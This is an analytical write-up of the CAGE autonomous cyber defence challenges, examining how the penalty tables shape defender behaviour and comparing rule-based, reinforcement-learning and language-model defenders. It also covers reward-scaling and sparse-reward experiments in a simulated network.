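Canary used RemoveOtherSessions for just over 80% of its actions. This habit makes sense here, unlike the Cardiff agent's many Removes in Challenge 2, which were nearly all useless. The malware's attempts to break into a neighbour succeed half the time, and the simulator flags only half of the attempts. If the neighbour does nothing, a successful intruder gains full control in the next step. A drone that always uses RemoveOtherSessions clears 90% of these intruders, which lowers the chance of losing the drone from 50% to 5% per attempt.

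RemoveOtherSessions can't protect a drone when the malware already on it activates, because the malware has full control from the start. With a 5% chance per step, this happens about 25 times in a full game. The defenders have to retake those drones, and a swarm that relied on RemoveOtherSessions alone lost 82% of the maximum.

Under this score, defenders have no reason to limit retakes while bandwidth is available. If three neighbours try to retake the same drone at once, and their chances are independent, they succeed 98% of the time. The attempts use 30 units of the drone's bandwidth and normally lose no points. On a real drone, evicting the software in control might interrupt navigation or a camera feed, but the score counts only messages.

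Retaking drones at random did no better than sleeping. Each retake takes up an agent's turn, during which its own drone is open to attack, and most random retakes probably hit a healthy drone or one out of reach. Retaking only when there were signs of an attack helped a little but still did worse than never retaking. False alarms may be one reason. The simulator wrongly flags 15% of retakes as malicious activity, so one unnecessary retake can set off another. The malware also gives no sign when it listens in, whereas Canary detects any drone that has gone quiet.

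The results for blocking are clearer. Two of the simple defenders differ only in how they respond to signs of an attack, and the one that blocked traffic lost 225 points more than the one that retook drones. The blocking defender never lifted its blocks, so each one could keep stopping legitimate messages for the rest of the game. Canary blocked traffic in fewer than one in ten of its actions and lifted its blocks after retaking a drone. It used AllowTraffic more often than BlockTraffic, which Hicks and colleagues attribute to blocks that the malware had set up. Canary's own rules also contribute, because every repair ends with AllowTraffic but more than a fifth of repairs skip the block. Nobody has published a version of Canary without blocks, so it is unclear whether its brief blocks helped.

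Canary also depends on the malware following its script. The malware never broadcasts a false canary from a drone it has taken over or accuses a healthy drone of being infected. A real attacker who knew the protocol could do both, and false accusations would lead the swarm to use its free blocks and retakes on healthy drones, disrupting its own users. Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to try this and leave the problem to future work.

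## Challenge 4: scoring by the work users could not do

Challenge 3 deducted points when users' messages failed. Challenge 4 extends the idea to the computer network of a military base, where simulated users work on their own machines and connect to services elsewhere. The defender loses points when users can't do this work or reach those services. According to *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), it makes no difference whether the attacker or the defender caused the failure, so the defender can lose points by resetting a machine, just as it can when the attacker attacks one.

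### Five defenders and three phases

TTCP divides the base's network into four parts:

- **Headquarters** has three security zones (public access, administration and offices), and one blue agent defends all three.
- **Deployed Networks A and B** each have a restricted zone and an operational zone, with one blue agent per zone.
- **The contractor network** has a single zone, which controls the drones. No blue agent defends it.

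The attacker starts on a random machine in the contractor network and always keeps a foothold there. It spreads by exploiting other machines, and users can also let it in by opening a phishing email or connecting to a compromised service. Each zone can contain one red agent, which may hold several machines at once.

A game has three phases. In Phase 1, every mission has the same low priority. Network A's mission takes priority in Phase 2A and Network B's in Phase 2B. An operational zone may not connect to any other zone during its mission, and the restricted zone next to it may then connect only to headquarters.

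Actions now take different amounts of time, and an agent can't cancel an action once it has started.

| Blue action | Steps | Red action | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Fast scan of a host | 1 |
| Analyse | 2 | Quiet scan of a host | 3 |
| Deploy a decoy | 2 | Exploit | 4 |
| Remove | 3 | Escalate privileges | 2 |
| Restore | 5 | Impact or Degrade | 2 |

The fast scan has a 75% chance of triggering an alert and the quiet one 25%.

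Because of these durations, a blue agent that starts Remove immediately after a successful exploit can still be too late to prevent escalation. Remove takes three steps, and the attacker needs only two more to gain full control. But the agent often has more time, because the official attacker picks its next host at random and may turn to another machine first.

### Three kinds of failure

The score has three categories of penalty. The first applies when a user's local work fails, the second when a user fails to reach a service, and the third when the attacker uses Impact or a user connects to a compromised service. CAGE Challenge's *BlueRewardMachine*, the reference page for the code that calculates the score, lists the same categories and describes the score for each step as the sum of its penalties at the values for the current phase.

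TTCP publishes one table of values per phase. The three numbers in each cell below are the points lost for failed local work, a failed connection, and Impact or access to a compromised service.

| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
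| Operational Zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

Penalties are highest in the operational zone whose mission is under way. The defender loses as many points there for one user who can't work as for ten in most other places.

Unlike in Challenge 2, the attacker can control a server for the whole game without affecting the score, as long as it leaves the services alone and no user connects to one that it has compromised. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic because real attackers often compromise systems without making them unavailable.

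An attacker with full control of a machine can use two actions to do damage that counts toward the score. The Degrade action makes the user's work on that machine fail more often. The Impact action succeeds only on the servers that run the operational service.

### Restoring a machine during a mission

TTCP's tables list no penalty for Restore, but Rice and colleagues found in the code that the simulator still deducts 1 point each time, the same flat penalty as in Challenge 2. TTCP says that users can't work on a machine while a blue agent restores it, which takes five steps. The total points lost to a Restore should therefore depend on what the user was trying to do during that time.

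The *Agents* tutorial on the official CAGE Challenge site shows the output of one sample step, in which 14 of 48 users did local work, 15 connected to a service and 19 did nothing. These counts are consistent with users choosing among the three actions with equal probability, which the calculations below assume. All 15 connections went to machines with addresses ending in 251 to 254, and none of the users doing local work was on such a machine. Servers therefore probably have no users, although TTCP describes users on every host.

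Suppose the attacker has full control of a user's machine in Operational Zone A, and a Restore stops the user's local work for five steps. In Phase 1, the expected loss is 5 × 1/3 × 1, or about 1.7 points, plus the flat 1 point for the Restore, which totals about 2.7. In Phase 2A, each failure loses 10 points instead of 1, so the total is about 17.7.

The defender loses no points for leaving the attacker on the machine until the attacker uses Degrade. TTCP doesn't give the failure rate of degraded work, so the rate of one half used in the table is an assumption.

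| User machine in Operational Zone A | Phase 1 | Phase 2A |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost by restoring it | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Points lost per step by leaving the attacker there | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| Steps until leaving it loses more | 16 | 11 |

The tenfold penalty multiplies both the loss from waiting and most of the loss from restoring, so the mission makes a repair only somewhat more attractive. (If the user's outgoing connections also fail during the Restore, the Phase 1 figures rise to 4.3 points and 26 steps. The Phase 2A figures stay the same, because failed connections in that zone lose nothing.) As in Challenge 2, the stronger reason to repair a user's machine is that the attacker can move from it to other machines, a risk this calculation leaves out.

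The two phases differ much more for a server. An average zone has 6.5 user machines and 3.5 servers. In Phase 1, users in both of Network A's zones can connect to the operational servers. If they choose evenly among the zones and servers open to them, a Restore that takes one operational server offline for five steps loses about 3 points in failed connections, plus 1 for the action itself. Each Impact on that server loses only 1 point, so the Restore would have to prevent more than four Impacts to improve the score. In Phase 2A, failed connections lose no points, so the same Restore loses 1 point in total, while a single Impact loses 10.

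Oddly, while the mission is running, the defender loses 1 point for resetting a server that supports it but almost 18 for resetting one user's machine. The defender is right to repair the server quickly, since Impact is so damaging. But, as in Challenge 2, the penalty is the same whether or not anyone is using the server.

The figure for user machines is probably too high on average. In the tests by Rice and colleagues, KEEP, the graph-based defender, completed 77.1 Restores per game. If each had stopped one user's local work for five steps at the lowest penalty, the interruptions would have lost about 128 points. But KEEP lost 187.32 points in total, including 77.46 from the flat charge, which leaves only about 110 for interruptions, attacks and everything else. Either many of KEEP's Restores were on servers, or the simulator doesn't keep a machine unavailable for all five steps. The code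 describes the flat charge as a penalty for downtime, which would make sense if the charge stood in for the interruption. If it were the only penalty, a Restore would break even after 11 steps in Phase 1 and 6 in Phase 2A, including the five steps it takes.

Rice and colleagues also tested how much extra Restores improved the score. They wrote a supervisor program with access to the true state of the network. It ordered the responsible blue agent to restore a compromised host, but only if the agent was free and at least 32 steps had passed since the supervisor's last order to it. Against the official attacker, KEEP's agents made 25 more Restores per game with the supervisor than without it. This improved the score by 37.5 points before the flat penalty for Restores and by 12.5 points after it, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 25.7 for the latter. H-MARL Expert, the other leading defender,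 gained 3.3 points, which could be random variation.

Even a supervisor that always knew where the attacker was could hardly improve the score by restoring more, because the official attacker does too little damage per machine. Against the more aggressive attacker that Rice and colleagues designed, the same supervisor improved KEEP's score by 624.9 points.

### Closing the firewall

BlockTraffic takes one step and has no penalty of its own, but the defender loses points for every user who then fails to reach a service. TTCP's wording suggests that the size of the penalty depends on the user's zone.

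Consider a block between Operational Zone A and Restricted Zone A in Phase 1. The operational users may connect to two zones, so half of their attempts fail, at 1 point each. The restricted zone's users have six places to go, so a sixth of theirs fail, at 3 points each. With 6.5 users in each zone, the expected loss per step is

6.5 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 + 6.5 × 1/3 × 1/6 × 3 ≈ 2.2 points.

(The penalty is 3.6 if the service's zone sets it.) KEEP lost an average of less than 0.4 points per step, from all causes, against the official attacker. A block that interferes with permitted traffic is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents an unusually serious attack.

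When Phase 2A begins, the same block no longer incurs a penalty. Users attempt only connections that the current phase's rules allow, and those rules now forbid all traffic into or out of the operational zone. The zero in the table makes sense because the organisers want the zone isolated, and a defender that isolates it disrupts no users.

A good firewall policy is simple. Each blue agent's observation shows which connections the current phase forbids and which the firewall blocks, so the agent can block any forbidden connection that is still open. It also has to reopen the connection when Phase 2B begins, or the defender loses about 2 points per step. A block does not stop an attacker who is already inside the zone or who gets in through a phishing email.

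The zero penalty is harder to justify for connections within the zone, because users in an active operational zone can still connect to its own servers and presumably need to. If those servers were all down, the failed connections would lose no points, whereas in Phase 1 they would lose 1 point each.

### Penalties in a network with no defender

The contractor network has some of the largest penalties of Phase 1, even though no blue agent works there and the attacker can't be evicted. If the attacker uses Impact on a server there, the blue team loses 5 points. Because the blue team can't do anything about these losses, they add noise to the score and don't help an agent learn, much like the messages to unreachable drones in Challenge 3. The losses are sometimes small. In tests against ten attackers, KEEP lost only 22 points from all causes in its best single game.

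The 5-point penalty for a failed connection is different because blue agents elsewhere can cause or prevent some of those failures. An obvious defence is to cut off the contractor network, where the attack begins. In Phase 1, blocking traffic between that network and one restricted zone would lose about 3 points per step, by the same reasoning as before. When Phase 2A starts, the penalties in the contractor network fall to zero. The rules also forbid its traffic with Restricted Zone A, so blocking that traffic loses no points. Blocking its traffic with Restricted Zone B, which is still allowed, would lose only about half a point per step.

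A defender guided by these penalties would leave the attacker's main route open during planning and close it later. The organisers may have intended this, since the contractor's staff control the drones and the base may need them most during planning. But it gives the attacker all of Phase 1 to use that route.

### The two missions don't match

The penalties for the idle restricted zone differ between the two missions, although the missions' penalties should mirror each other. TTCP says that every mission outside Network A has the same low priority in Phase 2A, as does every mission outside Network B in Phase 2B. The permitted connections in the two phases are also exact mirror images.

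| Event in the idle restricted zone | Phase 2A (Zone B idle) | Phase 2B (Zone A idle) |
|---|---|---|
| Local work fails | 1 | 1 |
| Connection fails | 1 | 3 |
| Impact or access to a compromised service | 1 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the score should therefore protect Restricted Zone A more carefully after its mission than Restricted Zone B before its own. Nothing in the scenario explains this difference. TTCP's description gives both idle zones the same priority, though one could argue that a network that has just finished a mission still holds sensitive equipment.

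A mistake in the table seems more likely. The 3 points for a failed connection in Phase 2B match the Phase 1 value, as if someone had updated one table but not the other. The reward calculator's reference page doesn't list the values, so it can't confirm either explanation. Rice and colleagues compared TTCP's description with the code and noticed the missing Restore penalty, but the asymmetry isn't among the six defects they list.

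The penalty differences probably had little effect on the leaderboard, because they are only 2 points per event and every entrant faced the same penalties. They matter more when comparing a trained agent's behavior in the two phases. If the agent protects one restricted zone better than the other, the differences in the penalty table may be the reason.

### Decoys take time

Placing a decoy still loses no points, since Restore is the only blue action with a penalty. But each decoy takes two steps, during which the agent can't respond to anything else. An average zone has ten machines, so placing one decoy on each takes 20 steps. The headquarters agent has three zones and would need 60. The simulator also randomly picks the service each decoy imitates, so agents can no longer benefit from matching decoys to hosts, as they did in Challenge 2.

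A successful decoy still wastes more of the attacker's time than the defender's. The attacker's exploit takes four steps and then fails, and the attempt alerts the defender.

The attacker can now check for decoys with an action called DiscoverDeception, which takes two steps. It misses half of the decoys and wrongly reports a decoy 10% of the time. The official attacker doesn't use it often. Rice and colleagues list its probabilities: once it has scanned a host in a subnet it has already mapped, it checks for decoys with probability 25% and launches an exploit with probability 75%. Suppose it keeps choosing in this way until it either launches an exploit or detects the decoy. The exploit comes first with probability

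0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 86%.

Detection therefore makes decoys only slightly less likely to work. The time they take up may be the larger drawback.

An experiment by Rice and colleagues illustrates the time decoys take. They tested hand-written defenders with and without decoys against their aggressive attacker, while the supervisor ordered extra Restores. When the supervisor waited for agents to be free, the defender that used decoys heavily lost 413.37 points per game and the one without decoys lost 372.64. A third defender, with a decoy on every server, lost 380.56, too close to the score without decoys to distinguish the two.

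When the supervisor didn't wait, the heavy decoy user fell 243.6 points behind. Its agents were busy 31.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the version without decoys, and the simulator discards orders to busy agents. As a result, only 26.4 of the supervisor's 58.9 Restores per game went through, compared with 39.3 of 55.9 without decoys, and the defender still lost points for the discarded ones. These were simple rules that served as controls, so the results don't rule out a better use of decoys. In Challenge 2, by contrast, several of the best entries relied on decoys.

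### Analysing and restoring in turn

*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) describes Challenge 4 as a test designed for teams of learned agents. Simple rules did very well, as they had in Challenge 3.

PUNCH Cyber entered three agents, and its repository, *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions*, describes the rule behind the team's best result. In each zone, the agent uses Analyse on one machine, restores it if it finds malware, and moves on to the next. It doesn't place decoys, block traffic or try Remove before restoring.

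The rule needed one change to the standard observation, which doesn't include the results of Analyse. The team looked up those results in the simulator's raw output and marked a machine as infected if it contained a file with a "density" above 0.9.

If the agent finds nothing, a full round takes 20 steps in an average zone and 60 at headquarters. Each infection it finds adds five steps. An intruder could therefore go unnoticed for some time, but the delay is rarely disastrous because the official attacker often spends its time scanning. Analyse loses no points, and the agent checks first, so it seldom wastes a Restore. A faster attacker would probably expose the weakness of a fixed rota, particularly at headquarters.

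The best-documented results for Challenge 4 are as follows.

| Defender | How it chooses actions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | Written rules choose among trained policies | 129.53 |
| PUNCH, first version (3rd place) | Written rules | 142.72 |
| PUNCH, second version (4th place) | Written rules | 167.25 |
| KEEP | Trained policy | 193.68 |
| PUNCH, PPO | Trained policy | 1,113.1 |
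| Does nothing | None | 6,592.68 |

PUNCH's learned agent would have placed 11th. It had the same information about infected files as the second version of the rule, so the extra information doesn't explain the rule's success. The team also corrected a fault in the standard software that put the same action in different positions for different agents, which would have made a shared policy harder to train. Even so, the learned agent lost almost eight times as many points as the best rule.

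The two versions of the rule used the same loop but finished 24.53 points apart, and some of that difference may be due to chance. Rice and colleagues estimate that KEEP's average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart, so the order of the leading entries is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between PUNCH's rules and its PPO agent.

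H-MARL Expert follows a similar pattern. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) split the job into investigating hosts, recovering hosts and controlling traffic, and trained a separate policy for each. Written rules determine which policy acts. The agent investigates when there are no signs of an attack, and the recovery policy chooses between Remove and Restore when a host shows signs of compromise.

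Like PUNCH, the team added information about malicious files to the observation, and it also gave the agents a memory of past alerts. The team credits the result to prompt recovery before attacks could escalate. When it trained a policy to make the top-level choice instead, the agents did about as well as ordinary independently trained ones, which lost around 182 points. Knowing when to switch from investigating to repairing seems to matter more here than fine control over either task, and people could write a rule for switching more easily than the agents could learn one.

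### How often the leading defenders restored

H-MARL Expert beat KEEP by 50.89 points in the tests by Rice and colleagues. Most of that difference comes from the penalty that TTCP's tables leave out.

| Points lost per game | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Flat charge for Restore | 77.5 | 37.2 |
| Everything else | 109.9 | 99.2 |
| Total | 187.3 | 136.4 |

Without the charge, H-MARL Expert would have been only about 11 points ahead. This is a breakdown of the scores, not a prediction, because the two defenders might have learned to behave differently without the charge. An entrant who relied on the published tables could not have known that halving the number of Restores was worth 40 points, although a learning agent would have encountered the charge in training.

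KEEP also restored many hosts that probably didn't need it. By its developers' own measure, 45.6% of its recovery actions were correct. Rice and colleagues wrote a rule that got 65.2% right and recovered more hosts. But when the rule sent commands without checking whether agents were busy, it lost 332.97 more points than KEEP. Nearly all of that difference came from the penalty for Restores, because the rule kept repeating the order. When it waited for free agents, its score was too close to KEEP's to tell which was better.

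The 1-point penalty for each Restore can also help readers spot inconsistent results. HC-MARL, another hierarchical defender, reportedly lost 146.2 points per game, but a table of its actions in separate trials lists between 227 and 233 Restores per game. Those Restores alone would have lost it more than 146.2 points. Rice and colleagues suggest that the scores omit the penalty, or that the agent restored far less often in the scored games.

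### What learned and language-model defenders did

Castro and colleagues compared the actions that a KEEP agent and an agent driven by OpenAI's language model o3-mini each took in one game. The KEEP agent mostly used Monitor, Sleep and Remove. The researchers interpret this as a passive strategy that keeps Restore and blocking as last resorts to avoid disrupting users.

That interpretation needs some correction. KEEP cannot choose Sleep, and the simulator records a Sleep whenever an agent is still busy with an earlier action. Rice and colleagues therefore think the Sleeps in the chart came from the simulator's record. Many of them may have been the later steps of a Remove or Restore. Choosing Monitor amounts to waiting, as it did in Challenge 2. KEEP's 77 Restores per game also took up about 15% of its five agents' combined time, which is a lot for a last resort. However, its tendency to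 avoid blocking traffic does fit the large penalty for blocking permitted connections.

The language model tended to choose decoys and Analyse and to avoid Restore. Castro and colleagues left the scoring rules out of its instructions, so it didn't learn this from the score. They told it to act as a cybersecurity expert and explained that Restore and blocking could disrupt users, which may be why it avoided them. They also didn't give it Sleep as an option. In 101 of the 499 steps they analysed, the model's reasoning concerned a decoy that was still being set up, and it typically ordered an Analyse in the meantime. The simulator would have discarded any Analyse ordered while the agent was busy.

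Teams of only language-model agents did much worse than KEEP. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, they lost an average of 2,547.2 points across several attackers, compared with 493 for a version of KEEP that Castro and colleagues had trained themselves. Each test consisted of only two games. KEEP also had the advantage of training on the score, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would do if it knew the rules.

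Against one attacker that concentrated on Impact, the language-model team lost more points than a team that did nothing. Castro and colleagues argue that the score did not reflect the network's security, because it counts only lost availability and the attacker held high privileges on a few machines. With two games, the result could be chance, but the scoring rule does allow it, because a defender that interrupts users without stopping the attacker loses points for both the interruptions and the attack.

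*Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions trained defenders chose most often at each stage of an attack. The agents tended to use Analyse and decoys while the attacker was still scanning, and stronger measures after it had broken in. But they often chose Analyse even for hosts where the attacker had full control and had already mapped the subnet. The paper found no consistent link between what the attacker did and how the defenders responded. Analyse is reasonable if an agent doesn't yet know it has lost the host. PUNCH's rule uses Analyse constantly, but follows it with a Restore when it finds malware.

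## Experiments that changed the rewards

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute have tested the effects of the reward by changing it and keeping the rest of the defender the same. In 2023 they changed the sizes of the Challenge 2 penalties, and in 2026 they replaced those penalties with much simpler rewards. These tests give clearer evidence of what a penalty does than comparisons between teams' entries, because the teams also chose different training methods and observations.

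### The Challenge 2 winner under resized penalties

Bates and colleagues retrained the winning Cardiff design on the patched simulator under several sets of penalties. For each set and each attacker, they trained 15 agents from scratch for 75,000 games each, then tested them over 1,000 games of each length. At every training step, the simulator returned both the altered reward, which the agent learned from, and the original reward, which the researchers used to measure performance. All losses below are therefore calculated with the official formula.

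| Original penalty | All divided by ten | All times ten | Only the larger ones times ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The researchers list the penalties by size, not by the event that triggers them. Losing a server and using Restore both carry a 1-point penalty in the original scoring, so the last column presumably raises the penalty for Restore to 10 as well.

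| Penalties used in training | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 50 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 17.0 |
| All times ten | 16.1 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 17.2 |
| All divided by ten | 15.9 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 43.7 |
| Only the larger ones times ten | 15.7 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 42.2 |

Against B-line, none of the changes made a statistically significant difference to the final score, but they did affect how fast the agents learned. Agents with either set of enlarged penalties were ahead for the first 10,000 games, and agents with the reduced penalties took the longest to catch up. Against Meander, two of the changes made the defender lose about two and a half times as much as before.

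### Why dividing by ten should not matter

If every penalty shrinks by the same factor, so does the total for every game. A policy that lost 17 points on average now loses 1.7, and one that lost 44 loses 4.4. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the best policy is the same as before. The agents trained on the reduced penalties had the same goal as the original ones but failed to reach it, so the extra 27 points they lost came from the training process.

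Bates and colleagues suggest that such small and infrequent penalties give too weak a signal. The quantity that PPO maximises shows one way this could happen:

L = L_clip − c₁L_value + c₂S

The first term grows when the policy favours actions that turned out better than expected. L_value is the error in the agent's predictions of future reward. S measures how random the policy is, and including it keeps the agent exploring. Dividing the rewards by ten divides the first term by ten and L_value, which is normally a squared error, by a hundred, while S stays the same. Unless the program rescales these values first, the pressure to stay random becomes ten times stronger relative to the pressure to improve. A penalty of 0.01 for a lost user machine could easily be too small to outweigh it.

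Earlier studies had also found that training can be sensitive to the size of the rewards. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that multiplying the rewards by a constant more than doubled PPO's results on three simulated movement tasks. Its explanation is that rewards should be similar in size to the agent's initial predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), which tested a different training method, found that rescaling rewards had large effects that varied from task to task. The effect also varied for the Cardiff agents, since dividing their rewards by ten did lasting harm against one attacker and none against the other.

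Reward clipping is a common technique that cuts off any value outside a fixed range. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) found that it did slightly better than a set of more elaborate methods. But clipping the CAGE penalties at 1 point would make the penalty for a step of Impact on the operational server no larger than that for a Restore.

### Changing the exchange rates

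Multiplying only the larger penalties does change which policy is best. The penalty for a Restore now equals that for a hundred steps of a lost user machine, instead of ten. Considering that machine alone, a reset is justified only if it keeps the machine clean for more than 100 steps, and no game lasts that long. The ratios among the larger penalties stay the same, so the penalty for one step of Impact still equals that for ten Restores.

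An agent could therefore learn the uneven penalties perfectly and still do badly on the official score, because its training rewards favored leaving user machines to the attacker unless that endangered a server.

The Meander results look like this kind of neglect. Between steps 50 and 100, the agents trained on the uneven penalties lost about 0.52 points per step, compared with 0.16 for the original agents. A defender loses 0.4 points per step when an attacker holds all four user machines. The losses varied little from game to game, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so they probably came from small, steady losses rather than occasional large ones on the operational server.

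The agents trained on penalties divided by ten lost almost the same amount per step, 0.53. Perhaps both groups learned to protect the servers and gave up the user machines, one because the penalty was too small to learn from and the other because it was relatively low. The scores can't confirm this, because a defender that used Restore every second step would lose points at a similar rate. Neglect of the user machines would show less clearly against B-line, which takes one user machine and then heads for the servers, where the penalties remained relatively large.

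Testing each new exchange rate took another 15 training runs per attacker, a practical drawback of combining everything into one number. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) criticizes weighted sums because they fix the trade-off before training and give the eventual user no way to change it. It describes a CybORG game with separate objectives for defending the network and keeping it usable, and agents trained to balance them. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses Challenge 2 defenders to compare changing the reward during training with adjusting the finished policy while it is in use.

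### Points for a quiet step

Bates and colleagues also tried giving the agent either 0.1 or 1 point whenever the original reward for a step was zero. They left the penalties unchanged.

This isn't the same as adding a constant to every reward, because a step with any penalty earns no bonus. It makes user machines more valuable. With a bonus of b points and no other host compromised, restoring a user machine pays off when it stays clean for more than

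(1 + b) / (0.1 + b)

steps, counting the step of the Restore. That is 10 steps without a bonus, 5.5 with the small one and fewer than 2 with the large one.

Making user machines more valuable hardly changed the scores. Over 100 steps against B-line, the average loss went from 15.99 to 15.46 with the small bonus and 15.85 with the large one, and the researchers don't consider the improvement statistically significant. Against Meander, it went from 17.00 to 17.01 and 17.21. Lowering the relative value of user machines, by contrast, coincided with a large loss. The original agents may already have been cleaning user machines promptly to keep the attacker away from the servers, in which case an extra reason to do so would change little.

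The researchers add that the bonus didn't teach agents to game the reward, for example by avoiding scans of machines that might be compromised. But skipping these scans would have gained an agent nothing, because the simulator calculates the reward from the true state of the network. A more plausible loophole was to tolerate user-level access, which carries no penalty and so doesn't interrupt the bonus.

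Curiosity, the self-generated reward that had helped in Challenge 1, made results slightly worse, raising the average loss over 100 steps to 18.1 points against B-line and 19.0 against Meander. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) later gave the Challenge 2 winner another kind of bonus and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The paper warns that the method was developed on the test scenarios themselves, so the results do not test it independently.

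### Sparse rewards and the ground truth score

In 2026 Elizabeth Bates, Chris Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis, who had also run the earlier experiments, asked whether defenders need so many penalties at all. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* compares the standard CAGE formula with sparse rewards, which respond to only one or two outcomes. (The 2023 work had called the CAGE penalties sparse because many steps bring none. The newer work calls them dense because they put a number on many different states and actions.)

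Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a common measure. The usual one, total reward, favours agents that trained on it. It can also miss an intrusion if it is calculated from the state at the end of each step and the defender restores the compromised machine before then.

The researchers' alternative is a ground truth score. For step t it is

max(m_intra, m_end)

where m_intra is the number of compromised hosts during the step and m_end the number at its end. If the attacker holds three hosts and the defender recovers one before the step is over, the score is three. The researchers average this over all steps, and lower is better. (An earlier version in Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, describes a single point for any step with a compromised host. Some scores there exceed 26 points per step, so that version must have counted hosts as well.)

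The agents trained only against the B-line attacker in MiniCAGE, a faster, repaired version of the Challenge 2 simulator. Each reward type had 25 training runs of 2.5 million steps, followed by 1,000 test games of 100 steps.

| Reward type | What the agent receives at each step |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is confined to the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
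| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above |
| Standard | The Challenge 2 penalties |

The sparse positive reward must leave out User0, since the attacker always holds that machine and the agent could otherwise never earn the point.

### What the agents did in MiniCAGE

All figures except the first two are averages per game. The last row applies the official formula to every group.

| | Sparse positive | Sparse negative | Sparse positive-negative | Standard |
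|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts per step | 1.29 | 2.77 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised hosts per step, worst 5% | 3.11 | 3.64 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Privileged accesses, user hosts | 20.64 | 1.07 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Privileged accesses, enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privileged accesses, operational server | 0.33 | 11.55 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Impacts | 0.28 | 4.93 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
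| Restores | 66.33 | 28.60 | 75.18 | 85.58 |
| Points lost | 137 | 225 | 101 | 99 |

The main result is a small difference, 1.29 against 1.41 compromised hosts, and the 95% confidence intervals (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51) overlap slightly. The relative difference is probably larger than it looks, because the count seems to include User0. For both groups, the score is about 1.07 higher than the number of privileged accesses per step, as expected if User0 always counts and most other intrusions last a single step. Without User0, the counts are roughly 0.29 and 0.41, so the first is about 30% lower.

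The groups differ much more in where the attacker gained privileged access. About 93% of its privileged accesses were on user machines when it faced the sparse positive agents, while nearly two thirds were on enterprise hosts when it faced the standard agents. The researchers consider the first pattern much closer to what a network owner would want, because user machines have the fewest privileges.

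They blame the standard penalties for the second pattern. A Restore offsets its own penalty sooner on a server than on a user machine, so the agent has a reason to save its Restores for servers. Under the formula, it also has little reason to stop the attack earlier. If each attempt by B-line takes one Restore to repel, the defender loses 1 point per attempt at either a user machine or an enterprise server. Waiting to repel the attack at the server adds a penalty of only 0.1 per step for the user machine that the attacker still holds.

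Some of the researchers' other complaints about the formula are less convincing. They point out that the penalty is the same for an attacker on the operational server as for one on an enterprise server, even though the first is much closer to Impact. But the agent maximises its total reward, which already includes the 10-point penalty that may follow. The equal penalties could slow learning, but they don't mean the best policy treats the two servers alike.

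### The operational server

The sparse positive agents suffered about nine times as many Impacts as the standard agents. They let the attacker onto the operational server only once every three games, but they had almost as many Impacts as accesses. The standard agents let the attacker onto the server about eight times per game and nearly always recovered it before the attacker could disrupt it.

The rewards explain this difference. Under the sparse positive reward, a step earns nothing whether the attacker holds a single laptop or the factory's main server is down. The agent learns to return the network to a clean state, but has no separate reason to save the most important machine first. It also gets little practice at saving that machine, because the attacker rarely reaches it.

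The sparse positive agents lost 137 points per game under the official formula, against 99 for the standard agents. They scored worse even though they prevented about 28 more privileged accesses to enterprise hosts and the operational server per game and allowed only 0.25 more Impacts, or one extra Impact for every 113 accesses prevented. The formula penalizes one step of Impact as much as ten steps of privileged access to one server, so these counts alone would suggest a better score than the standard agents'.

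The published counts account for only about 73 points of this loss, assuming each access lasted one step and each Impact carried a 10-point penalty. The agents may sometimes have left the server disrupted for many steps. If the penalty continues until a Restore, a count of Impact actions would not show the added loss. The median loss is consistent with this. It was 0.97 points per step, lower than the standard agents' 1.09, so a minority of very bad results probably raised the average.

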